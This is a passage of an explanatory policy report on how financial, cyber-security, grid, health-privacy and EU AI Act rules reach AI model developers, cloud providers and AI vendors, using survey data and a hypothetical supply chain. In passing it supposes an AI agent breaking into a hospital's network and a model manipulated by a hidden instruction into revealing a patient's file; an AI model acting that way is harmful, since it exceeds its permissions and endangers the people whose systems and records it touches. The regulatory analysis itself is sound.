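The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Treasury told MPs that these were the largest cloud providers to the British financial sector.

On 17 November the Treasury also designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These companies mostly supply financial data, investment software and payment technology. Neither round of designations included a specialist model developer. Google trains frontier models, but the Treasury designated its cloud company, for its cloud services.

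All the big cloud companies sell access to models, including models that other companies developed. If a bank buys another developer's model through a designated cloud company, its contract is with the cloud company, which the regulators oversee. But they oversee only that company's systemic services to finance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the companies but not the services, so an outsider can't tell whether any model is included. That seems unlikely so far, because the Treasury chose the first four companies for their size as cloud providers.

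Some failures of a model would fall under the rules even without a separate listing. If an outage at B's data centre makes the model unavailable, B's cloud service has failed, and the failure is probably systemic. It is much less clear that B has broken any rule about resilience if an attacker manipulates the model with a hidden instruction while B's machines work normally.

B's duty to manage its supply chain may help a little when B resells A's model as part of a systemic service, because A is then B's supplier and B should check A. As under DORA, this duty doesn't help when A only rents B's servers. The regime therefore covers B if it is one of the four, covers A at most through B, and doesn't cover vendor C.

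### The argument for naming AI developers

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, wanted the regime to go further. In a January 2026 report, it said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. According to Reed and colleagues, the committee saw the sector's reliance on a few US technology companies as a major vulnerability and also asked for AI-specific stress tests. A large cloud outage in October 2025 had already affected numerous financial firms.

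The government replied in April that it expected to make its first designation decisions "by the end of this year". In July, several months before that deadline, it designated cloud companies but no AI developers. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the designations and was milder than the January report, saying "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider naming specific AI firms. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee wanted the matter monitored closely. The Treasury intends to designate only a small number of suppliers.

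Others have since strengthened the committee's case. The Mills Review, an independent review that the FCA commissioned, expects much of finance's critical infrastructure to run on AI by 2030 and says concentration among model providers may become a more important source of systemic risk. On 26 November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial stability, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it also warned that AI was tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

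Both are forecasts or general warnings. To designate A under section 312L, the Treasury would need to show that a failure of A's own services could threaten the financial system. The best evidence on that is the new survey of how financial firms use AI.

### The 2026 survey

The Bank of England and the FCA published the successor to their 2024 survey on 26 October. Participation was voluntary. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. Firms described their AI systems, identified the ones most important to them, and rated risks now and over the next one to three years.

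The most striking result is that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. That doesn't mean half of all banks depend on outside AI for something vital. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, gives the other numbers needed to interpret it. The last two rows of this table follow from the first three by simple arithmetic:

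| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of all AI systems that firms rated highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the highly material systems | 35% | 53% |
| Share of bought-in systems that were highly material | about 17% | about 10% |
| Share of in-house systems that were highly material | about 16% | about 5% |

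In 2024, AI systems that British financial firms bought from suppliers were about as likely to be highly material as those they built themselves. By 2026, they were nearly twice as likely. The highly material share of both groups fell, presumably because firms added many minor systems, but the number of highly material systems rose, and more than half of them now come from suppliers.

The two surveys had different respondents and scope, and the regulators warn against comparing them directly. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so the percentages may reflect a few large institutions more than a typical one. On the other hand, 53% could understate the dependence on developers, because a bank that builds an assistant around A's model may well report the assistant as its own.

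The survey is also good evidence for the FSB's view that banks can't do much to monitor AI companies, which limits what indirect oversight can achieve. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. About half said they had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or influence.

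It is weaker evidence that a developer is already critical. Although 80% of the firms in the full survey had deployed AI agents, only 2%, or about two firms, had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. If A's service stopped tomorrow, many staff would work more slowly and some important systems would fail, but most payments would probably still go through.

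Firms expect that to change. 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63% did so for the next one to three years. Designating a third party takes about six months and preparing to do so takes longer, so the Treasury would be wise to start before firms are fully dependent.

From 18 March 2027, the UK will have better data because financial firms must report operational incidents and submit a yearly register of their material third-party arrangements. The regulators plan to use the registers to identify candidates for designation. As in the EU, though, a register will show developer A only if it covers the companies that supply the bank's direct supplier.

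### Foreign suppliers, conflicting rules and missing expertise

Reed and colleagues support regulating the AI supply chain, but in their July 2026 paper they raise three objections to doing so through regimes like this one. Microsoft helped fund the research, and one of Microsoft's companies became subject to the regime the same month. The paper's calls for caution could serve Microsoft's interests, although its main conclusion doesn't obviously do so.

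Many of the suppliers are foreign, and their governments may object to British oversight. British regulators propose to cooperate with a supplier's home regulators. Reed and colleagues think this may work well if the home country has similar rules, but advise caution if it doesn't. They cite a US government response to a British consultation about growing up online, which is a far more contentious subject than the resilience of banks.

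The record so far is encouraging for the Treasury. In July it designated European subsidiaries of US cloud groups, and in November two US entities, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P. BlackRock said it looked forward to working constructively with the regulators. But a company gives up little by accepting designation. The real test would come if the regulators demanded something expensive or restricted a company's business, and the US government took the company's side.

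Britain would be in a weaker position in a dispute with A than in one with a payments company. Its market is smaller than the EU's, and Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. A could decide that serving British banks wasn't worth the trouble. Smith blames regulatory friction for existing delays, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures show that companies sometimes launch later, or not at all, outside their home market, but they can't show what effect designation would have, since no British regulator had designated a model developer.

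The second objection is that countries may write contradictory rules for the same supplier. Reed and colleagues concede that this may not be a major problem in finance, where countries coordinate closely. Five of the nine British designations concern groups that are also on the EU's list: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. The British regulators, who already cooperate with the EU authorities, say they designed the regime to be compatible with others. Bloomberg still asked for "a coherent global approach". Duplicated paperwork seems more likely than contradictory rules, at least while only two such regimes are involved.

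The objection about expertise is harder to answer. The British regime requires regulators to combine what they learn from banks and suppliers to identify weaknesses in the system as a whole. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the experience to do this. They argue that perhaps only the major AI companies have the necessary knowledge of AI, and that the law might require those companies to do the analysis instead.

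They are probably right about how a model fails. A's engineers know far more about that than anyone at the Bank of England, and the survey suggests that A's customers couldn't supply the knowledge the Bank lacks. But systemic risk also depends on who uses the model and for what. A can see its own sales, but it can't see that 12 of C's customers are banks, that those banks all use the same cloud, or that they have the same fallback plan. The regulators can see this more easily, especially once they have the registers. A would also have an obvious interest in finding that its own failure would do little damage.

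It would be sensible for A to explain how its service can fail and for the regulators to work out the consequences. The regulators could send in outside experts to check A's account, and the Mills Review has recommended that the FCA develop its own AI tools for supervision. All of this requires a right to question A, which designation would provide. The shortage of expertise is therefore partly a reason to designate A, but also a good reason not to expect quick results from designation.

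### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Outside finance, the main British security law is the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services, including cloud computing. As introduced in November 2025, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres above a certain size and to medium and large managed service providers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, meaning companies whose failure could disrupt an essential service badly enough to harm the economy or daily life.

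Companies under the bill would have to give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The highest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A supplier with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined about €1.5 billion, twice the maximum it would face under NIS2. The known sanctions under the financial regime do not include fines.

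If a hospital buys the assistant, the law already covers B as a cloud company, and the bill would cover its larger data centres too. The bill would also cover C if it manages systems for the hospital and isn't too small, but might not if C only sells software. A has no category of its own, so whether it is covered is as uncertain as under NIS2 unless a regulator designates it as a critical supplier.

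The government has added to its plans several times. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that in August 2026 it raised the possibility of a ban on buying from risky vendors for essential services. Such a ban could stop hospitals from buying from an AI supplier even if British inspectors had no way to visit that supplier.

The most important change for AI companies came on 19 October, when the government tabled an amendment on AI and cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes the clause, describes a much larger power, under which the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those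 that refuse. She adds that the developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier.

The two descriptions are compatible, because an investigator trying to learn why an agent broke into a hospital's network would need to examine the agent. If Smith is right about the scope, this would be the first British security law to give the government direct powers over A, and it could apply after the kind of failure that the 2018 regulations do not cover. Her complaint about scrutiny also has some merit, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to debate it, on 26 October.

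The same package would limit information sharing with other countries to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That still includes the US, where the developers most likely to be involved are based.

The bill was therefore near the end of its passage in late October. Even if it has become law since, the AI powers are unlikely to bind any developer in December 2026, because the government plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation first. On 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks, including that there are no statutory powers for access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to stop a dangerous system.

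## United States rules for banks, power companies and hospitals

In the United States, the rules for suppliers differ by industry, and there is no equivalent of DORA or the British regime for critical third parties. Banking regulators can examine a supplier directly, without designating it first. The standards for the electricity grid bind only the utility. Health privacy law reaches furthest down the supply chain, binding almost every company that handles patients' records for a hospital, including subcontractors of the hospital's suppliers. All three sets of rules predate today's AI services, so their effect on developer A, cloud company B and vendor C depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

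### Which bank suppliers the government can examine

Around 1960, small US banks began setting up joint companies to process cheques, and in 1962 Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act so that supervisors could oversee work done outside the bank. The main provision today is section 1867(c) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. When a bank has a service authorised by the Act performed for it, "by contract or otherwise", regulators can examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

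The dated list of services in the U.S. Code includes sorting cheques, calculating interest and mailing statements, and ends with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Another section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 1864*, covers services to other customers. According to the American Bankers Association's *Bank Service Company Act*, the regulators interpret the duty to notify them as covering data processing, internet banking and mobile banking. An assistant that tells customers their balance and starts payments fits that interpretation well, so C is probably covered.

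It is less clear whether the Act covers A and B. The Act applies to the performance of the service, whoever signed the contract, so examiners could arguably examine A's model and B's servers because the assistant uses them. A might argue that it sells a general-purpose tool and performs no banking service. The regulators may also not know that A is involved, because the bank's notice concerns its contract with C.

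### How the examinations work

*Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, by Richards, a former manager of the Federal Reserve's IT supervision programme, is the best public account of how federal examiners oversee banks' technology suppliers. She estimates that about 600 of roughly 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in technology. They visit suppliers, follow a handbook that the banking agencies share, and report their findings. The programme came to cover more than 200 suppliers. Several agencies jointly examined the 12 to 20 largest, including payment processors and the companies that run banks' main account systems.

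The agencies sent each report only to the supplier's client banks, and neither the banks nor the supplier could disclose any of it. Richards explains that regulators feared suppliers would advertise an examination as an endorsement. The agencies never published the list of the largest suppliers. They restructured that part of the programme in 2018.

This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether they have ever examined a model developer, and the lack of any announcement proves little. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper on third-party risk management that several trade groups published in May, encourages regulators to study whether the Act is broad enough for the technology companies banks now depend on, and predicts that AI developers will become critical suppliers "in the near future". No developer had probably been through a full examination by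 then, because banks would have received the report on any developer that served them. They couldn't have mentioned it, but if such a report existed, their trade groups would have had little reason to raise the question this way. Cloud companies have had at least some attention, since Federal Reserve examiners reportedly visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

There is little evidence that the examinations make suppliers safer. Richards found only a few public enforcement actions and describes two, both written agreements, which are a mild form of enforcement. One, in 1999, concerned First Data's preparations for the year 2000. The other, dated November 2013, concerned the disaster recovery plans of the software company Jack Henry. Richards doubts that regulators could impose anything harsher. The text of the Act gives her some support, because it applies the ordinary enforcement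 powers over banks to service companies that banks own, but mentions only regulation and examination for outside contractors.

Richards would keep the power for narrow purposes, such as the 2021 rule on reporting cyber incidents, and would add clearer powers to intervene when a supplier is in trouble. She thinks bank examiners are poorly placed to judge sophisticated global technology companies. She isn't neutral, because she was told in the late 1990s to scale the programme back, but she cites two inspectors general who found similar problems. In 2017, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that the programme for the largest suppliers had no formal governance structure. In 2023, the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) found that reports could take six months to reach banks and were often out of date by then.

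### What banks want from the power

The trade groups are more hopeful, though they agree with the Financial Stability Board that a bank can't credibly threaten to leave a large AI developer. They suggest that banks report suppliers that refuse to provide necessary information, so that regulators can see patterns and decide whom to examine. They think suppliers would cooperate more if regulators clearly said they were prepared to use the Act, even without an examination. Banks say it already helps to show a reluctant supplier the relevant passage of the regulators' guidance.

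The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors don't recommend relying on the Act immediately. People at their roundtable raised three obstacles: too few examiners, doubts about which suppliers the Act covers, and the difficulty of examining a technology company with methods designed for banks. The co-authors and the Association answer that these are mostly matters of priority, because only a handful of cloud companies and model developers matter, while more than 4,000 banking organisations have to question those same suppliers separately. That is a good answer to the shortage of examiners, but it doesn't address whether examiners have the expertise to assess AI.

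The same paper asks regulators to confirm that a bank's duties extend only to companies it has a contract with. The bank would then have to check C, and perhaps how C manages its own suppliers, but it wouldn't have to check A. This is reasonable, since the bank can't check A properly. But it would leave checking A entirely to regulators who, as far as outsiders can tell, haven't yet examined a developer.

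So far, the regulators' plans concern older kinds of supplier. Core service providers such as Fiserv supply banks' payment and compliance software. In January 2026, banks and financial technology firms asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to increase oversight of these providers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026). Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) describes an earlier consultation in which the OCC asked whether it should share examination reports with more banks.

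On 11 September the regulators proposed new guidance on third-party risk and issued a joint statement on supervising core providers to community banks, both listed in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the regulators complained that core providers sometimes give banks little information. If C is a core provider that has added an assistant to its banking software, closer supervision may cover the assistant. Supervision of a specialist AI vendor would probably not change.

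### What regulators ask banks about AI

Most of the regulators' recent work on AI concerns how banks use it. In October 2026, Reuters reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced models. They asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). In June, the questions had been about access to data, governance and outside vendors (The Financial Express, 2026, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

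A bank can answer the question about Chinese models from its own records if it chose the model, or by asking C if it didn't. It can say much less about whether anyone can control A's agent.

The written guidance is incomplete. The regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk, announced in the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), includes a section on vendors' products. But *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. The OCC announced in April that the three federal regulators would formally request information about banks' AI, including agents, but such a request creates no new rules (The Daily Record, 2026).

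In September, an umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks published questions state examiners may ask about AI and documents they may request (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave federal examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence".

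Examiners may find it harder to act on what they learn. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that regulators had recently raised the threshold for formally criticising a bank, and that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked them to reverse the change because of AI-enabled risks.

### The gap for credit unions

Credit unions are financial cooperatives that take deposits and make loans, as banks do. Their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can check how a credit union manages its outside service providers but can't examine the providers themselves. Congress gave the NCUA the power to examine providers in 1998, because of concern that computers would fail in the year 2000, and let that power expire at the end of 2001.

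GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a May report on AI in financial services, identified this power as one of two tools that the banking regulators have and the NCUA lacks. Credit unions were already using outside AI for loan decisions, data processing and customer support, and typically couldn't afford to build their own. GAO repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting the power. The other missing tool was adequate guidance on managing the risks of models. The NCUA's 2016 guidance covered only models of interest rate risk. GAO recommended that the agency broaden it, and the NCUA generally agreed.

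The NCUA's chairman, Kyle Hauptman, told GAO that the power to examine suppliers might reduce the quality and quantity of services they offer credit unions, FedScoop reported. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page instead offers credit unions resources for doing their own checks on AI vendors.

Congress has considered the power but hasn't granted it. A House committee approved an earlier bill in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Representative Bill Foster introduced another on 2 September 2026, citing AI-assisted attacks as a main reason, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Rep. Foster Introduces Bill to Improve Financial Sector Security* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Strengthening Oversight for the Financial Sector Act of 2026* (2026) is very short and, for credit unions, would mainly delete the subsection that made the old power expire. It would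 also give the Federal Housing Finance Agency similar authority over suppliers to the large government-sponsored mortgage companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Foster will have to reintroduce it.

The Defense Credit Union Council, a trade group, opposed the bill the next day. Stverak (2026), in *DCUC Letter to Rep. Foster Third Party Authority*, warned of duplicate examinations, higher costs and less competition among vendors. Stverak also makes the fair point that authority "is not, by itself, a cybersecurity control". The Council's president asked Congress to identify the specific gap first, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*. The Council would accept a narrower power over serious security risks at critical suppliers, according to The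 Credit Union Connection's *Why a Defense Credit Union Group Is Pumping the Brakes*.

Both sides cite credit unions' dependence on a few companies as evidence. *NCUA Third-Party Vendor Authority*, an undated brief from NAFCU, another trade group, says that about five companies control some 85% of credit union data. NAFCU concluded that the NCUA could simply use existing reports on such companies. An American Banker opinion piece, *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it*, argues that this dependence is dangerous because one successful attack could cut off millions of people from their money.

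NAFCU's solution works for a large company that also serves banks, but only if the reports arrive promptly, and the FDIC's inspector general found that they often didn't. It doesn't work for an AI vendor that sells only to credit unions, because no banking regulator has a reason to examine that vendor. It also doesn't help with A if no report on A exists. The bill would therefore close a gap for C, but for A it would give credit unions only what banks have now, which is a power that might apply and that nobody is known to have used.

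### New York's financial regulator

State regulators add their own rules. The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises many banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, has been a model for other states. On 21 October 2025 the department published guidance on suppliers, including suppliers of AI tools. *New York Issues Guidance to Strengthen Oversight of Third-Party Cybersecurity Risks* (Werner, 2025) reports that a firm should check a supplier's access to data, its encryption and its use of subcontractors before signing a contract. The contract should cover incident notices, access controls and where the supplier stores data. When the contract ends, the firm must confirm that the supplier has deleted or returned the data and can no longer get into the firm's systems.

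The guidance creates no new duties, but the department said it would consider failings in future enforcement. As in DORA's first layer, the bank remains responsible for C's weaknesses. A New York bank's dependence on A or B does not give the department similar authority over them.

In September 2026 the department told firms that the launch of powerful new AI models is the kind of major development that can require an updated risk assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Part 500 already requires firms to review their assessments at least once a year, and sooner if a change in business or technology materially alters their cyber risk. A bank may therefore have to reassess its defences because A has released a model that helps attackers, even if the bank buys nothing from A. Because developers release new models so often, firms will need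 to decide which releases matter, or they will spend much of the year rewriting assessments.

### Power companies and the grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Their legal authority covers the grid's users, owners and operators, so when FERC ordered a standard on supply-chain risk in 2016, it told NERC not to place duties directly on suppliers. That standard, CIP-013, has applied since October 2020.

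Under CIP-013, a utility must have a written plan for assessing the security risks of a product or service before it buys. The plan must also include a process for dealing with six matters when it negotiates with a supplier:

- notice of security incidents at the supplier that could affect the utility
- coordination of the response to such incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should no longer have access
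- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and updates are genuine and unaltered
- controls on the supplier's remote access

A senior manager must approve the plan at least every 15 months. If the utility doesn't follow it, the penalty can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Under the standard, the utility doesn't have to prove what the contract says or how the supplier performs under it, and it doesn't have to renegotiate existing contracts. The utility can comply by following its process and then buying from C, even if C refuses to promise notice of incidents. If C promises notice and doesn't give it, C hasn't broken the standard. In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the requirements for identifying, assessing and responding to supplier risks, but those duties will still fall on utilities.

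The definition of a covered system matters even more for AI. CIP-013 applies to control systems with a medium or high impact on the grid, along with certain systems that protect them. A device generally qualifies if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes of when it was needed. An assistant that summarises manuals probably fails this test, while one that opens switches itself would probably meet it. The assistant in the CSIRO researchers' hypothetical case, which gave a tired operator unsafe switching advice, falls somewhere between. A utility that classifies such a tool as advisory can buy it without following CIP-013, even though its advice might do as much damage as a faulty control system.

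These standards are hard to apply to cloud services because they describe particular devices inside a secured physical space, although they do not forbid cloud computing. A utility that ran a covered control system in B's data centre would have to show who could enter the room, who could access each server and when B updated it. B moves work among thousands of shared servers, so it would struggle to supply that evidence. Utilities have mostly kept these control systems out of the cloud. Since January 2024, revised standards have made it clearer how utilities can store sensitive information about these systems in the cloud. NERC began a project on broader cloud rules in 2023.

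This awkward fit has protected the grid's most important controls from outages at B and mistakes by A, because a customer can usually use A's model only over the internet. It has also made it harder for utilities to use the best models to defend those controls. A utility could instead install a downloadable model on its own machines. CIP-013 would apply to the purchase if the model were part of a covered system, but the utility would have to run and protect the model itself.

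### Hospitals and their business associates

Hospitals must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its rules also apply to "business associates" (companies that create, receive, maintain or transmit identifiable health information on a hospital's behalf). Business associates have been directly liable under the current rules since 2013, and the Department of Health and Human Services can investigate and fine them without going through the hospital.

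If C sells a hospital an assistant that summarises doctors' notes, C becomes a business associate as soon as it receives the notes. If C sends them to A's model on B's servers, A and B normally become business associates too, because the definition includes subcontractors at every level. The law requires a written agreement at each step, but a company has the duties even if it hasn't signed one, because they come from what it does with the data. B is covered even if it stores only encrypted records and has no key.

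An AI service provider can fall outside the health privacy rules in several ways. It may receive only data from which the hospital has properly removed patients' identities, or it may supply software that runs entirely on the hospital's machines, with no access to the records. The rules also don't cover a public chatbot when a patient types in her symptoms on her own initiative, because nobody is providing that service on a hospital's behalf. If a nurse pastes a patient's record into the same chatbot without an agreement in place, the hospital has probably broken the rules, and the developer may also have duties once it learns that it holds the record.

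The HIPAA Security Rule requires A, B and C each to analyse the risks to electronic patient records and reduce them to a reasonable level. They must control and log access, train staff, and have plans for backup and emergencies. A company that has a breach must tell the customer above it in the chain within 60 days. Some measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means a company can do something else if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable for it.

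These duties deal best with the theft of records. They probably also apply when a hidden instruction makes an assistant reveal another patient's file, although the Security Rule has no specific test for prompt injection. They help only partly with an outage, because they protect access to records but don't guarantee that an AI service will keep running. They may not cover the theft of A's model weights at all if no patient information went into the weights.

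The department proposed a much stricter rule in January 2025. It would make nearly all the measures compulsory, including encryption and a second login step. Organisations would have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months and be able to restore critical systems within 72 hours. A business associate would have to tell its customer within 24 hours of activating its emergency plan. Each year it would also have to give the customer written verification, based on an expert's analysis, that it had the required technical protections. The department discusses AI in the proposal, and expects organisations to include AI tools that handle patient records in their risk analysis.

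The department estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and industry groups, including the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. The department's agenda set a target of May 2026 for a final rule. The proposal would allow about 240 days after publication to comply, so even if the rule were published on schedule, no one would have to comply by early December 2026. For now, AI service providers have to meet the older, looser requirements.

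### The Change Healthcare attack

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that processed claims and payments for much of the US health system. They used stolen login details on a remote access service that didn't require multi-factor authentication, spent several days inside the company's network, and then encrypted its systems. AI played no known part. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about $22 million but still couldn't restore services quickly.

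Hospitals that weren't attacked themselves still couldn't submit claims or check patients' insurance. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth later estimated that the breach had affected about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

This is an example of concentration risk, and the Security Rule already bound the supplier directly. A legal duty to be secure wasn't enough without a specific requirement for a second login step and someone to check it beforehand. The department mostly investigates after complaints and breaches. A bank-style examination might have found the missing login step, since a generalist examiner can recognise such a basic fault. That is a good argument for examining suppliers in advance, even if examiners would struggle to judge a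 frontier model.

### One standard or several

| Customer and rule | Developer A | Cloud company B | Vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: Bank Service Company Act | Arguably, with no known examination | Probably, when it supports a covered service | Yes, for a covered service |
| Credit union: current law | No | No | No, only through the credit union |
| New York firm: Part 500 | Only if C passes terms on | Only if C passes terms on | By contract |
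| Utility: CIP-013 | No | No | Only through the utility's buying process |
| Hospital: HIPAA | Yes, if it handles patient records | Yes, if it handles patient records | Yes, if it handles patient records |

If A serves all three industries, it may face three sets of questions about the same computers, in addition to the duplication GAO has already found. In 2024, Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford proposed a committee under the National Cyber Director to develop common minimum requirements across sectors.

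Some banks want a similar simplification within finance. The Bank Policy Institute has called for harmonised federal oversight of AI in the sector, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors propose a "common app", a single set of basic questions for suppliers that all banks and regulators would accept. Banks could then focus on questions about their own use.

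FERC's approach to the grid illustrates the case for sector-specific rules. It wanted the supply-chain standard to give utilities flexibility because their systems and suppliers differ. For a related reason, the Defense Credit Union Council objects to a regulatory power that treats a critical data processor like any other vendor. The consequences of failure also differ greatly between sectors. A control system can damage the grid within minutes, a hospital must keep medical records confidential for decades, and a bank might manage without a chatbot for a week.

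The two approaches can be combined fairly easily. A common standard makes sense for how A protects its weights, limits its employees' access, installs updates and warns customers, because these hardly depend on who the customer is. Sector regulators would still decide what an assistant may do and how long the customer must be able to manage without it. Agreeing on who enforces the common standard is harder, because none of these regulators has clear authority over A for customers in all three industries. The proposals to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector raise the same question.

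## Laws that bind AI developers directly

Some newer laws apply to a company because of the AI it makes, regardless of who its customers are. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, including security risks. These laws cover developer A, which the rules for banks and hospitals mostly don't, but they hardly affect vendor C. Broader laws fill some of the remaining gaps. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products, and US law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive conduct by most companies.

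### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm in the EU that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model individually, and according to its guidance, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

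The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's security code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

A developer in this group must test its model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory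 passage, lists what a developer should consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, ways around the model's safeguards, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

This duty protects A's model more than it protects A's customers. A may have broken Article 55 if a thief copies the model's weights, but if the thief copies only a bank's records from A's servers, the bank has to rely mainly on its contract and on data protection law.

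### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 is closer to what a customer would want because it covers the finished system. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy or act as safety components in the electricity supply. The company that puts such a system on the market must make it resilient against outsiders who try to change how it behaves and, where appropriate, guard against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If C sells a bank a credit-scoring tool built on A's model, C has this duty, however small C is.

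These duties don't apply yet. An amendment adopted this year postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for most standalone systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For systems built into regulated products, they will apply from August 2028. Even then, many of the AI services that banks buy will fall outside Article 15. An assistant that answers customers' questions isn't normally high-risk, and the Act explicitly excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring category.

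### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns Article 55 into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

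Under Commitment 6 of that chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the developer first chooses a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand. They must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, and insiders. The developer then adopts measures to meet the goal. The Code's appendix lists many of them, including:

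- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
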